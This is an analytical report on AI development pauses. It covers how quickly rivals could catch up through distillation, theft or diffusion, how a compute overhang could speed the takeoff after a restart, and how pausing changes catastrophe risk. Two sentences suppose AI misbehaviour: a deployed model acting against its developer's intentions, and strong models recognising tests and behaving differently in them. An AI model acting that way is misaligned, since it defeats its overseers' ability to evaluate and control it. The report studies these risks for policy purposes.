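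Scher's estimate of catch-up progress may be too high for a rival approaching a stopped leader. The estimate comes from years in which the best models kept improving, so a developer trying to reach a given level could often learn from models well above it. A rival close behind a stopped leader would have no such model to learn from unless another developer had moved ahead. If only one American company pauses, another developer is likely to move ahead, and the paused company's rivals could then distil the models of the American companies that kept going.

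Much of the evidence on distillation comes from companies that object to it. Anthropic's paper *2028* accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

Anthropic has a clear interest in the matter, since it competes with these laboratories and wrote the document to argue for tighter export controls and action against distillation. It gives no figures for individual laboratories and doesn't estimate how much they gained. It suggests that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, compared with a current lead of at least several months, but doesn't say how much each measure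 would contribute. Epoch AI cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation is only part of the reason Chinese models have kept up. The accusations make it plausible that rivals would lose something important if the leader stopped, but they don't establish how much.

Anthropic notes that a laboratory also needs a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively, so a rival with very few chips could not make full use of the leader's outputs, however many it collected.

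Theft could give a rival the leader's abilities much faster. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against foreign governments, so a leader that races ahead may be building models that China soon steals. A pause would give the leader time to improve its security before it builds more powerful models. But its existing models and methods could still be stolen in the meantime, including any methods it was saving for the restart.

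How much rivals lose also depends on how much of the leader's work was reaching them before the pause. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leading companies may be able to keep their advances from spreading. They can keep methods secret, rely on data nobody else has, or develop techniques that suit only their own models and chips. A rival that never had access to this work loses nothing when the work stops, and it can still use what universities and other companies publish.

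### Who can use what accumulates

The table shows who could use each kind of unused method or data, and how soon it could help them.

| What accumulates | Who can use it | How soon it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Any developer with enough compute | Rivals can use them in their next training run; the leader has to wait for its restart |
| The leader's unpublished methods | The leader, and rivals that hire its staff or steal from it | In the next large training run, though some methods may fail at that scale |
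| Scale-dependent methods that nobody has found yet | Developers with large data centres | After experiments large enough to reveal the benefit |
| Ways to run models more cheaply | The developer that finds them, and others if it publishes them | Almost immediately, with existing models |
| Synthetic data | The developer that generated it, and anyone it sells to | When training resumes, with less benefit for much stronger models |
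| Task environments | The developer that built or bought them | When training resumes, until models master the tasks |
| Usage records | The developer that served the customers | When training resumes, if the rules allow it |
| Outputs of the leader's existing models | Rivals that can get access and have enough compute to train on them | During the pause, with smaller gains as they near the leader's level |

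## How long would a rival need to catch a leader that has stopped?

If one American company paused, another could probably catch up within weeks or a few months. If all of them paused, the most widely cited estimate is that Chinese developers would need about a year. That estimate assumes that Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American ones, and would slow down as they ran out of things to learn from them.

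### How far apart developers are

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the comparison also roughly indicates the gap between the two countries.

Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open-weight models, which had to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of resampled results. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. Moonshot's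 Kimi K2.6, one of the best open-weight models of the period, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5).

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar gap in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025. AISI warns that the narrower gap does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

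Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American frontier, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about eight months behind. CAISI's result is more trustworthy because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the extra gap in private tests may come from outside companies running the open models badly.

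Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. These figures compare only models that outsiders can test. American companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, so their real lead may be larger.

### Rivals at home and abroad

The gaps between American companies are much smaller. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch found that no later model had led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks. These counts are by model, so some changes may be a company replacing its own model.

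The companies were close together on Epoch's index in the spring of 2026. Two weeks after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in mid-April, scored almost exactly the same as the standard GPT-5.4 had six weeks earlier. Differences of a point or two are well within the index's margin of error, so it is often unclear which company is ahead.

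A company that pauses alone would therefore probably lose its lead over domestic competitors first, since they can make up a few weeks of progress without its help.

If the whole United States paused, its main rival would be China. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the American raw lead at about four to eight months, which agrees well with the measurements above. It estimates that China would take longer, about a year, to catch a halted United States, because China relies on American models and algorithms. The project concludes that the United States could slow down on its own for at most a year or so, and could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It does not show how it reached the one-year figure.

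### Why catching up can take twice as long as the raw lead

*Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan's working paper of November 2026, offers a simple explanation of how both estimates could be right. Gan divides the follower's progress into two parts:

follower's speed = a + d × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability between leader and follower, and d is the fraction of that gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion therefore helps a distant follower much more than one that has almost caught up.

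While the leader keeps moving, the gap can stay the same size and the follower can keep pace indefinitely. Once the leader stops, every month of progress by the follower narrows the gap, which reduces the next month's diffusion. Its own research continues. If a and d are constant, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

where G on the right is the gap at the moment of the halt. Setting G(t) to zero gives

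catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was moving at speed a + dG. At that speed, it would have covered the gap in G / (a + dG) months, which is the raw lead. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves a ratio that depends only on u = dG/a, the amount of diffusion relative to the follower's own research:

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

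Without diffusion from the leader, the ratio of the follower's catch-up time to the raw lead is 1. The more the follower depended on diffusion, the longer it takes to catch up.

If the raw lead is six months and catching up takes 12 months, the ratio is 2. Solving for u gives about 3.9, so diffusion must have supplied 3.9/4.9, or about 80 per cent, of the follower's progress before the halt. The table shows this case month by month. It measures capability in months of progress at the old pace, so the follower starts six months behind, moving at a speed of 1.

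| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed | Part of that speed due to diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

The 80 per cent figure is sensitive to the raw lead. If catching up still takes 12 months, a raw lead of four months implies that diffusion supplied 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and a lead of eight months implies 58 per cent. Under the AI Futures Project's range, the follower could therefore be producing anywhere from almost none to nearly half of its progress itself.

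Gan also calculates a fuller version in which compute grows and better models speed up research. This version starts at the beginning of the takeoff and gives similar results. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

A rival would need the extra months only if every frontier developer stopped. If only one American company stopped, a Chinese developer could keep learning from the others and would pass that company in four to eight months, the length of the raw lead. The company's American competitors would probably have passed it long before then.

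### A follower that does its own research

A rival that relies less on the leader catches up sooner. The table shows catch-up times in Gan's fuller model for followers that start six months behind but have different sources of progress. The second column compares the speed of the follower's own research with the leader's at the same date and level of capability. The last column uses Gan's rule for keeping a lead, which the next part of this section explains.

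| Progress from diffusion at the start | Own research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time | Smallest share of compute the leader must keep on capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 0.86% |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | about 4% |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | about 9% |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 25% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 50% |

In the last row, the follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from the leader. It catches up in less than the six-month raw lead because it has more compute than the leader had when doing the same research. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower does research about 1.4 times as fast as the leader did six months earlier. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth of the world's stock of compute, the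 same follower would need about 4.9 months.

This row describes a leading American competitor better than it describes China. Gan's equations give a catch-up time between five and six weeks for a company that is six weeks behind and has equal compute.

China is probably in the upper rows, but the first row may understate how fast it can do research on its own. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be if the leader had 1.7 per cent of its compute. The estimates mentioned earlier put American compute at nine to 16 times China's, so China has roughly 6 to 11 per cent as much. By the square-root rule, that would let Chinese developers do research at a quarter to a third of the American speed and catch up in about eight or nine months.

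A follower might also be slow for reasons other than compute. Chinese developers may have less experience with very large training runs, or use more of their chips to serve customers. Gan's low figure could be right for such reasons, but it is the value that makes the model produce a 12-month catch-up time. He did not derive it from evidence about Chinese laboratories.

A lower rate of diffusion can raise or lower the estimated catch-up time, depending on what else changes. If better security halved the rate at which the leader's work leaked, and the follower's own research stayed the same, Gan's catch-up time would rise from 12 to 14.9 months. But if researchers found that the follower had relied on diffusion less than they thought, they would have to conclude that its own research was stronger, and the estimate would fall.

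### Slowing down without being overtaken

A leader can also spend its lead gradually. Suppose it continues at a constant speed v. The gap then moves towards a fixed size:

final gap = (v − a) / d

If v is at least a, this is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. If v is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff first. The leader therefore has to move at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. It doesn't have to match the follower's total speed, because diffusion fades as the gap closes.

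In the worked example, a is 0.2, so the leader could slow to a fifth of its old speed and stay just ahead. At half speed, the gap would settle at about 2.2 months of progress at the old pace. The leader would now need about four and a half months to make that much progress, so it would still be that far ahead on the calendar. But slowing down first would leave less time for a full pause later. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower would need only about seven months to catch up, compared with 12 at the beginning.

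In Gan's fuller model, the leader normally devotes 50 per cent of its compute to capability research. It needs only 0.86 per cent to stay ahead of the follower in the first row of the table indefinitely. With 0.5 per cent, it loses its lead after about 20 months. The minimum is so low because the follower's own research is slow and because, under the square-root rule, a leader that gives up most of its research compute loses a much smaller share of its speed. Against a follower with 27 per cent of the leader's research speed, the minimum rises to about 4 per cent. Against an equally equipped rival, any permanent slowdown will cause the leader to be overtaken unless it finishes the takeoff first.

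The minimum of 0.85 per cent also leaves no margin, because the follower draws level just as the leader completes the takeoff, which lasts almost four years. At 5 per cent, the catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months, so the leader would have some time to respond if the follower were faster than expected.

A leader that is overtaken during a pause could still finish first. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months, and the follower keeps advancing and overtakes it. The leader still completes the takeoff first, less than four months after restarting. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slow research, while the leader returns with 64 times as much compute. A follower with stronger research could finish before the leader restarted. Even a temporary lead could matter if the follower used it to gain a military or political advantage.

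### How much support the one-year estimate has

Gan's model shows how a six-month raw lead could turn into a 12-month catch-up time, but it provides no independent evidence that it would. He took both numbers from the AI Futures Project and chose the rate of diffusion and the speed of the follower's research to fit them. The 81 per cent share for diffusion follows from these choices, and nobody has measured it, as the paper acknowledges.

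Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is the paper's only author. He used Anthropic's Claude for the algebra, for the code behind the calibration and simulations, and for editing, and he states that he checked all the output. The constant-speed formulas are easy to verify by hand, but the fuller model's results depend more on the code. His related papers, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, use the same takeoff model and also take its 18-month length from the AI Futures Project, so agreement among the three papers adds little confidence.

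When Gan doubles the length of the takeoff to 36 months, the share of diffusion rises only from 81 to 82 per cent. But he keeps the catch-up time fixed at 12 months, so the test cannot show whether 12 months is right.

A more important assumption is that diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. Suppose instead that each of the leader's discoveries reaches the follower after six months, perhaps because copying a new model takes that long. When the leader stopped, the follower would continue at full speed while the last six months of discoveries reached it, and would then have caught up even if it did no research of its own. Distillation probably fits Gan's assumption better, since a model gains less from it as it nears the leader's level. Published or stolen methods may fit the fixed delay better.

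Researchers could use the history of the Epoch index to compare these possibilities. If Gan is right, followers should, all else being equal, progress faster when they are far behind and slow down as they approach a leader that isn't moving. The year after GPT-4's release would be useful to study because the top score hardly changed, though the test would be imperfect, since OpenAI was still doing research and its competitors were rapidly increasing their investment. Better figures on how Chinese laboratories divide their compute would help researchers estimate the speed of those laboratories' own research. If American companies blocked distillation, researchers could estimate more directly how much a follower had depended on it by comparing the follower's progress before and after.

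A leader would find it difficult to measure a rival's pace during the pause and restart if the rival came too close. After three months, a follower on course to catch up in 12 months would have closed about 41 per cent of the gap, and one on course to catch up in six would have closed about 50 per cent. On the eight-point gap that Epoch measured between open and closed models, that is a difference of less than one point, while Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159. The faster follower might already have caught up by the time the leader could clearly tell the two cases apart from the scores, so a leader that wants to stay ahead should plan for the shorter time.

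### Would the rival catch up abruptly?

The rival makes no sudden jump in any of these calculations. In the worked example, the follower never moves faster than it did before the leader stopped, and it is slowest just before it catches up. The equally equipped follower speeds up only as its compute grows and its better models help with research. In both cases, the gap closes mainly because the leader has stopped.

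A domestic rival could still overtake the leader so soon that the leader would have little time for safety work. The formula also leaves out theft of the leader's best model, which would close the gap at once.

Progress can also look more abrupt than it is because outsiders see a rival's work only when the rival releases a model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. But in a joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models on cyber tasks. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to an American model released six months earlier. A paused leader could easily mistake a release like K3 for a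 sudden catch-up and restart earlier than it needed to.

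## Would progress after a pause be faster, and would that make it more dangerous?

A leader that paused for a year just as AI began to automate AI research would probably progress faster afterwards. In Gan's model, the leader's takeoff would last about 11 months instead of 18. Whether that would be more dangerous depends largely on whether speed makes each advance riskier, and nobody has measured that.

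Only the leader would get this speed-up, since a rival that never paused has no reserve of chips.

### How much a year's pause would shorten the takeoff

Gan's growth law, with his exponent of one half, is

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here xK is the compute used for capability research, and φ(F) is the current model's usefulness for that research. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and Gan assumes that φ(F) rises tenfold over that range.

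The law implies that the takeoff needs a fixed total of research effort, where each month's effort is the square root of that month's research compute. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so monthly effort doubles every 12. Over an 18-month takeoff without a pause, the total effort is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83. A laboratory that pauses for the first P months and finishes in month T has to supply the same total:

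2^(T/12) − 2^(P/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1

For a 12-month pause, 2^(T/12) is 3.83, so T is 23.2 months. The takeoff takes 11.2 months after the restart and ends 5.2 months later than it would have without a pause.

The laboratory restarts at twice the speed, but this advantage shrinks because it would also have received more chips during its takeoff without the pause. By the end, it is only about 1.35 times as fast as it would have been at the same capability if it hadn't paused. The takeoff therefore takes more than half as long as it would have without the pause.

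The table applies the formula to pauses of different lengths, all at the start of the takeoff.

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the restart | Delay at the end | Time in the upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | 0 | 2.9 months |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 1.4 months |
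| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 0.8 months |

Even without a pause, the laboratory crosses the upper half of the range in the last three months, because both its compute and its AI researchers keep improving. A one-year pause shortens those three months by about three and a half weeks.

The usefulness function φ cancels out of the formula, so the 11-month result doesn't depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement, as long as a takeoff without a pause would last 18 months. The result depends more on how fast compute grows. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth of the world's stock, the takeoff after a one-year pause would last 12.7 months. At Gan's original growth rate, a takeoff that would have lasted 36 months without a pause would last 26 months after one. Delays in building data centres and preparing large training runs would lengthen all of these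 times.

The calculation also assumes that the pause comes exactly at the start of the takeoff. If the pause came earlier, the leader would make up some of the lost time before the takeoff began. It would then start the takeoff less than a year late, with less than four times the compute it would have had without the pause, so the speed-up would be smaller.

### Would ten times the compute make progress five times faster?

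The AI Futures Project uses a simpler rule. It estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, according to Tom Davidson's article for Forethought. This means that speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.7, compared with Gan's 0.5.

If compute grew fourfold during a one-year pause, the explosion would therefore be about 2.6 times faster (4^0.7). Gan's formula uses an exponent of 0.5, which gives a factor of two. The difference matters little over a year. Raising Gan's exponent to 0.7 shortens the takeoff after a 12-month pause only from 11.2 months to 10.0, because the higher exponent also speeds up the laboratory that never paused.

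The gap between the two rules widens after a long pause. Davidson considers an international agreement that holds back software from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. By 2033, the world has about 100 times as much compute. Applying the rule twice makes the explosion 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year takes about two weeks. Under the square-root rule, it would be ten times faster and take about five weeks. By 2040, compute has grown another hundredfold, and the first rule makes the explosion about 600 times faster, so it would take less than a day.

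Davidson's 100-fold case depends on compute growing about fivefold a year. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, a pause would have to last about five years for compute to grow 100-fold.

A reader of Forethought's article objected that some steps take time no matter how much compute is available. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't shorten the wait. Suppose such waiting makes up a tenth of a year-long explosion and cannot be shortened. Speeding up everything else 25-fold would then reduce the year to about seven weeks, and a 600-fold speed-up would still leave more than five. Another reader made a similar point about training. AI models can generate ideas quickly, but today they acquire difficult new skills mainly through retraining, which takes much longer.

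AI researchers might avoid some of these waits, for example by replacing slow experiments with simulations, but they would still need time to find out whether the substitutes worked. The objection is therefore much stronger against the 600-fold figure than against the speed-up from a one-year pause, because that speed-up leaves most of a year for experiments.

### How holding back software could backfire

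*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, describes another way a pause could lead to faster progress. In its model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, so a tenfold increase in investment adds as much capability as a tenfold increase in software efficiency. The takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level.

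If software research stops while investment continues, developers reach that level with more chips and less efficient software than they otherwise would have. They then have more software improvements left to find, and more chips on which to run AI researchers that can find them. According to the post, software is the most important overhang because it is large and developers can use it up without building anything.

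Extra investment also increases the number of AIs doing research, because a company can run copies of a finished AI model on the chips that trained it. In the post's model, 100 times the investment allows ten times as many copies. These produce about three times as much research, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

The author compared a baseline with a case in which developers draw on the available investment three times as fast before the takeoff. Without the effect of running more copies, the takeoff's peak speed rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of compute-equivalent progress per year. With that effect, it rose from 24 (a tenfold improvement about every two weeks) to 52 (one every week).

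The post's author stresses that these absolute speeds are not forecasts. Several parameters are arbitrary, including a hundredfold jump in how quickly developers use up each overhang once the takeoff begins. The post also simulates extra investment rather than a pause, and its author infers that a halt in software research would have a similar effect. In a separate, more detailed model of takeoff speeds, raising investment also made the takeoff faster, which gives the inference some support.

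The model also leaves out the safety research that people could do with more time. It may overstate how many copies of an AI researcher a company could run after training, since developers often get better results by running fewer copies with more compute each. And if companies would have reached their maximum investment before the takeoff anyway, investing earlier would not change its speed. One commenter noted that the post errs in the other direction by treating the pool of possible investment as fixed, when it grows as chipmakers sell more chips.

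If a leader paused alone, the effect on its software would be weaker than in the post, because the leader could adopt whatever other developers published. Its software would fall behind its hardware mainly where rivals kept their work secret or where the leader had been ahead of everyone.

### Risk while waiting and risk while advancing

A faster takeoff is not always more dangerous, because some risks depend on how long dangerous models are in use. State hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month from having models of a given capability in use. For example, a deployed model might act against its developer's intentions, and each extra month gives it more opportunities to do so. Step hazard is the chance of catastrophe from each further gain in capability. This risk arises because nobody fully knows a stronger model's properties before training it.

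Gan combines the two, leaving aside any protection from safety research:

hazard per month = h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress

Here h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The total hazard over the whole takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that a takeoff at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. He assumes that state hazard and step hazard each contribute half of H.

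During a pause, the leader takes no further steps, but its existing models remain in use and state hazard continues. After the restart, the leader has more compute and passes through each capability level faster, so it accumulates less state hazard at each one. The total step hazard stays the same because the leader still has to gain the same amount of capability.

In Gan's scenario, the state hazard is about 0.0024 a month at the start of the takeoff and about 0.60 at the end, so a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to H. The faster climb afterwards subtracts 0.201, mostly at high levels of capability. H therefore falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 per cent, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. Useful safety research would be a further benefit.

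A later pause is less favourable because the leader waits with a more dangerous model. Gan finds that a 12-month pause adds as much risk as it avoids if it starts in month 12.8. By then, the leader has covered only about a third of the capability range, but its model's state hazard is more than nine times its starting level. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk if it produces no safety knowledge.

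Slowing down steadily also differs from pausing early, because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones, whereas an early pause adds all the waiting at the safest level. Gan considers a laboratory that cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of its compute throughout the takeoff and finishes a year late. If safety research achieves nothing, this slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

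The size of these effects depends on the overall level of risk. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 10 per cent, an early one-year pause would reduce it by about 1.2 percentage points instead of 4.7. The turning point would still be month 12.8, because the harms and benefits of waiting would shrink by the same proportion.

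The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff, for example because a very capable AI still under human control could help make its successors safe. If the danger continued, rushing through the last stage would not make the leader safe. The model also implies that an instantaneous takeoff would be safer than an 18-month one, because removing all the state hazard would reduce the risk from 75 to 50 per cent. Few people who worry about a fast takeoff would accept that conclusion. Most would reject the assumption that step hazard depends only on how much capability a developer gains, not on how quickly it does so.

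### What if speed itself adds risk?

The argument that speed can reduce risk also applies to technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that speeding up all technologies equally usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. Society would spend less time at each dangerous stage, and it would sooner become rich enough to give up more income for safety. They allowed for exceptions, including when the acceleration itself directly adds to the risk.

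In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may well be high. Stopping altogether is not safe if risky technologies already exist.

For an overhang, it matters how risk in their model depends on the rate of experimentation. In a passage that the commentary *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they explain that doing risky experiments earlier leaves total risk unchanged if the risk per year is proportional to the rate of experimentation. If it rises more than proportionally, so that running twice as many experiments a year more than doubles the yearly risk, faster growth adds risk. Even then, the safest rate of growth is above zero as long as existing technologies carry any risk.

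Gan assumes that the monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, so it doubles when speed doubles. He acknowledges that his result could reverse without this assumption. To show how much this matters, the next table keeps his assumption in one column and, in the other, applies his formulas with a step hazard that quadruples when speed doubles. Both columns start from a 75 per cent risk without a pause and assume that nobody learns anything about safety while waiting.

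| Length of pause at the start | Risk if doubling speed doubles monthly step hazard | Risk if doubling speed quadruples monthly step hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 73% | 76% |
| 12 months | 70% | 78% |
| 24 months | 65% | 85% |
| 36 months | 62% | 95% |

The choice of assumption changes the risk by about seven points for a one-year pause and by more than 30 for a three-year pause. A one-year pause leaves the risk unchanged if monthly step hazard rises with speed to the power of about 1.6.

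Nobody knows the real exponent, but it could plausibly be above one because some safety checks take a fixed amount of time. If developers need a month to test a model but can train its successor in two weeks, they will have to skip some tests or start the next step without the results. They may also discover a flaw only after several later models have inherited it. But AI models could carry out many of the checks, and a leader with four times as much compute could run more of them. A leader could also wait for the results whenever its testing fell behind, unless a rival was close enough to make it hurry.

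The comparison with economic growth is weaker for a takeoff that takes months. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument concerns faster progress in every kind of technology, along with growing wealth that leads people to spend more on safety. After a pause, AI capabilities might advance much faster than defences, laws or public willingness to pay for either. Faster progress could still reduce the time spent with dangerous technology, as they argue, but people would have little time to become richer and more cautious.

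### Time to study strong models and to adapt

A faster takeoff gives safety researchers less time with each new generation of models. This matters if the strongest models have problems that weaker ones lack, such as an ability to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Research on the older model during the pause might not prepare researchers for those problems.

In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause gives researchers 12 extra months with the model that exists at the start. Progress is then faster, so they lose about six months in the lower half of the capability range and about three and a half weeks in the upper half. If a month in the lower half is as useful as a month during the pause, a month in the upper half would have to be about seven and a half times as useful for the pause to leave researchers worse off overall. Someone who thinks almost all useful safety work requires nearly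 superhuman models could believe this. Someone who thinks current models are already good test subjects would see the pause as a clear gain.

Governments and the public face a similar trade-off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI capable of speeding up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, even though adding chips wouldn't make legislatures and courts work faster. These could include decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and the moral status of digital beings.

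AI researchers have raised this concern too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that most of its 25 interviewees saw serious risks in automating AI research. Some described scenarios in which regulation, institutions and human understanding fall behind the technology. The study collected experts' fears and didn't measure how much worse the outcome would be if a takeoff lasted 11 months instead of 18.

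A pause would give institutions more time in total, but less once the takeoff had begun. With a one-year pause, the takeoff would end after 23 months instead of 18. The extra time would help with preparations that people can make in advance, such as emergency powers, liability laws or protection for computer networks. It would help less with problems that people recognise only when they see the new systems. Governments that waited for the takeoff to begin before acting would have seven fewer months to respond than they would without a pause.

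### Does the rebound outweigh the delay?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay drafted in 2023, distinguishes the objection that an overhang makes a pause less helpful than it first appears from the objection that it makes a pause harmful overall. The second objection needs much stronger support, because the delay is the direct effect of a pause and the rebound is a second-order effect. Second-order effects sometimes outweigh direct ones, but the essay argues that people should be sceptical until someone shows that they do in this case.

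The essay illustrates what such a demonstration would need to show. Suppose that capabilities could rise steadily from 0 to 10 points over ten periods, or stay at 0 for nine periods and then jump to 10 in the last. The steady path gives researchers more time with powerful models. But it is better only if three things are true:

- Dangerous capabilities appear near 10 points, not at 2 or 7, where the steady path would arrive much earlier.
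- Developers really would make up all ten points in the last period.
- What researchers learn from models that are still safe also applies to dangerous ones.

The essay's strongest doubts are about a full rebound. A pause would reduce demand for chips, research tools and skilled staff, so these would grow more slowly. Many improvements also depend on earlier ones, so developers could not make them all at once when the pause ended. The essay concludes that a rebound would take away valuable research time only if it were much quicker than the takeoff that would otherwise have happened. If that takeoff would have lasted a couple of years, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

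By this test, the one-year pause in Gan's model has a real drawback, because it shortens the takeoff by almost seven months. But the takeoff still ends five months later, and most of the lost research time would have been spent on models in the lower half of the range. The essay's argument is convincing in this case. It is less convincing for Davidson's 100-fold increase in compute, even allowing for experiments that take a fixed time. A takeoff of two to seven weeks would leave almost no time to study a strong model before its successor replaced it.

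The effect of such a speed-up also depends on how dangerous the takeoff would have been without a pause. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion already had a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. He contrasts this with a world in which the risk of extinction was 10 per cent and a lack of compute would have prevented any explosion. There, accumulating compute could make an explosion possible. People who are optimistic about AI development without a pause therefore have more reason to worry about an overhang than people who expect disaster.

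The case for delay is weaker when only one leader pauses. The pause reduces demand for chips and researchers only slightly, so the supply of both keeps growing almost as before and a fuller rebound becomes more likely. The direct benefit is also smaller, because other developers can begin the takeoff without the leader. If the leader paused for a year while a domestic competitor a few weeks behind continued at its usual pace, the takeoff would be delayed by a few weeks at most, although the leader would still have the year to make its own models safer.

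## What do past pauses show about catching up afterwards?

Few technologies are known to have caught up rapidly after an outside event interrupted their progress. The clearest burst of activity came in 1961, when the Soviet Union ended a joint moratorium on nuclear testing and carried out 59 tests in about nine weeks. The AI pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, so any catching up would have been too small to measure.

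### Heninger's search for overhangs

In a 2023 survey for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies. He counted a case only if something external, such as a war or a law, had stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and the better input then drove rapid growth back to the old trend. He excluded pauses that happened because the next technical step was difficult.

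He searched two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time. AI Impacts' study of sudden technological progress has 21 cases, most of them histories of record performance. He looked at several hundred graphs in total and also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

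The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record rose extremely fast for two years. It still did not quite return to its pre-war trend before another pause began.

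Optical cables fit the expected curve better, because progress paused and then returned fully to the trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, since the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once instead of the usual one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them.

Heninger also considered Prohibition in the United States, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved greatly in those years, so alcohol could have become much cheaper to make once it was legal again. He found no usable cost data, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sharp fall in price.

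He knew of no good example of an overhang. He still considered one plausible for AI, but thought progress was more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate.

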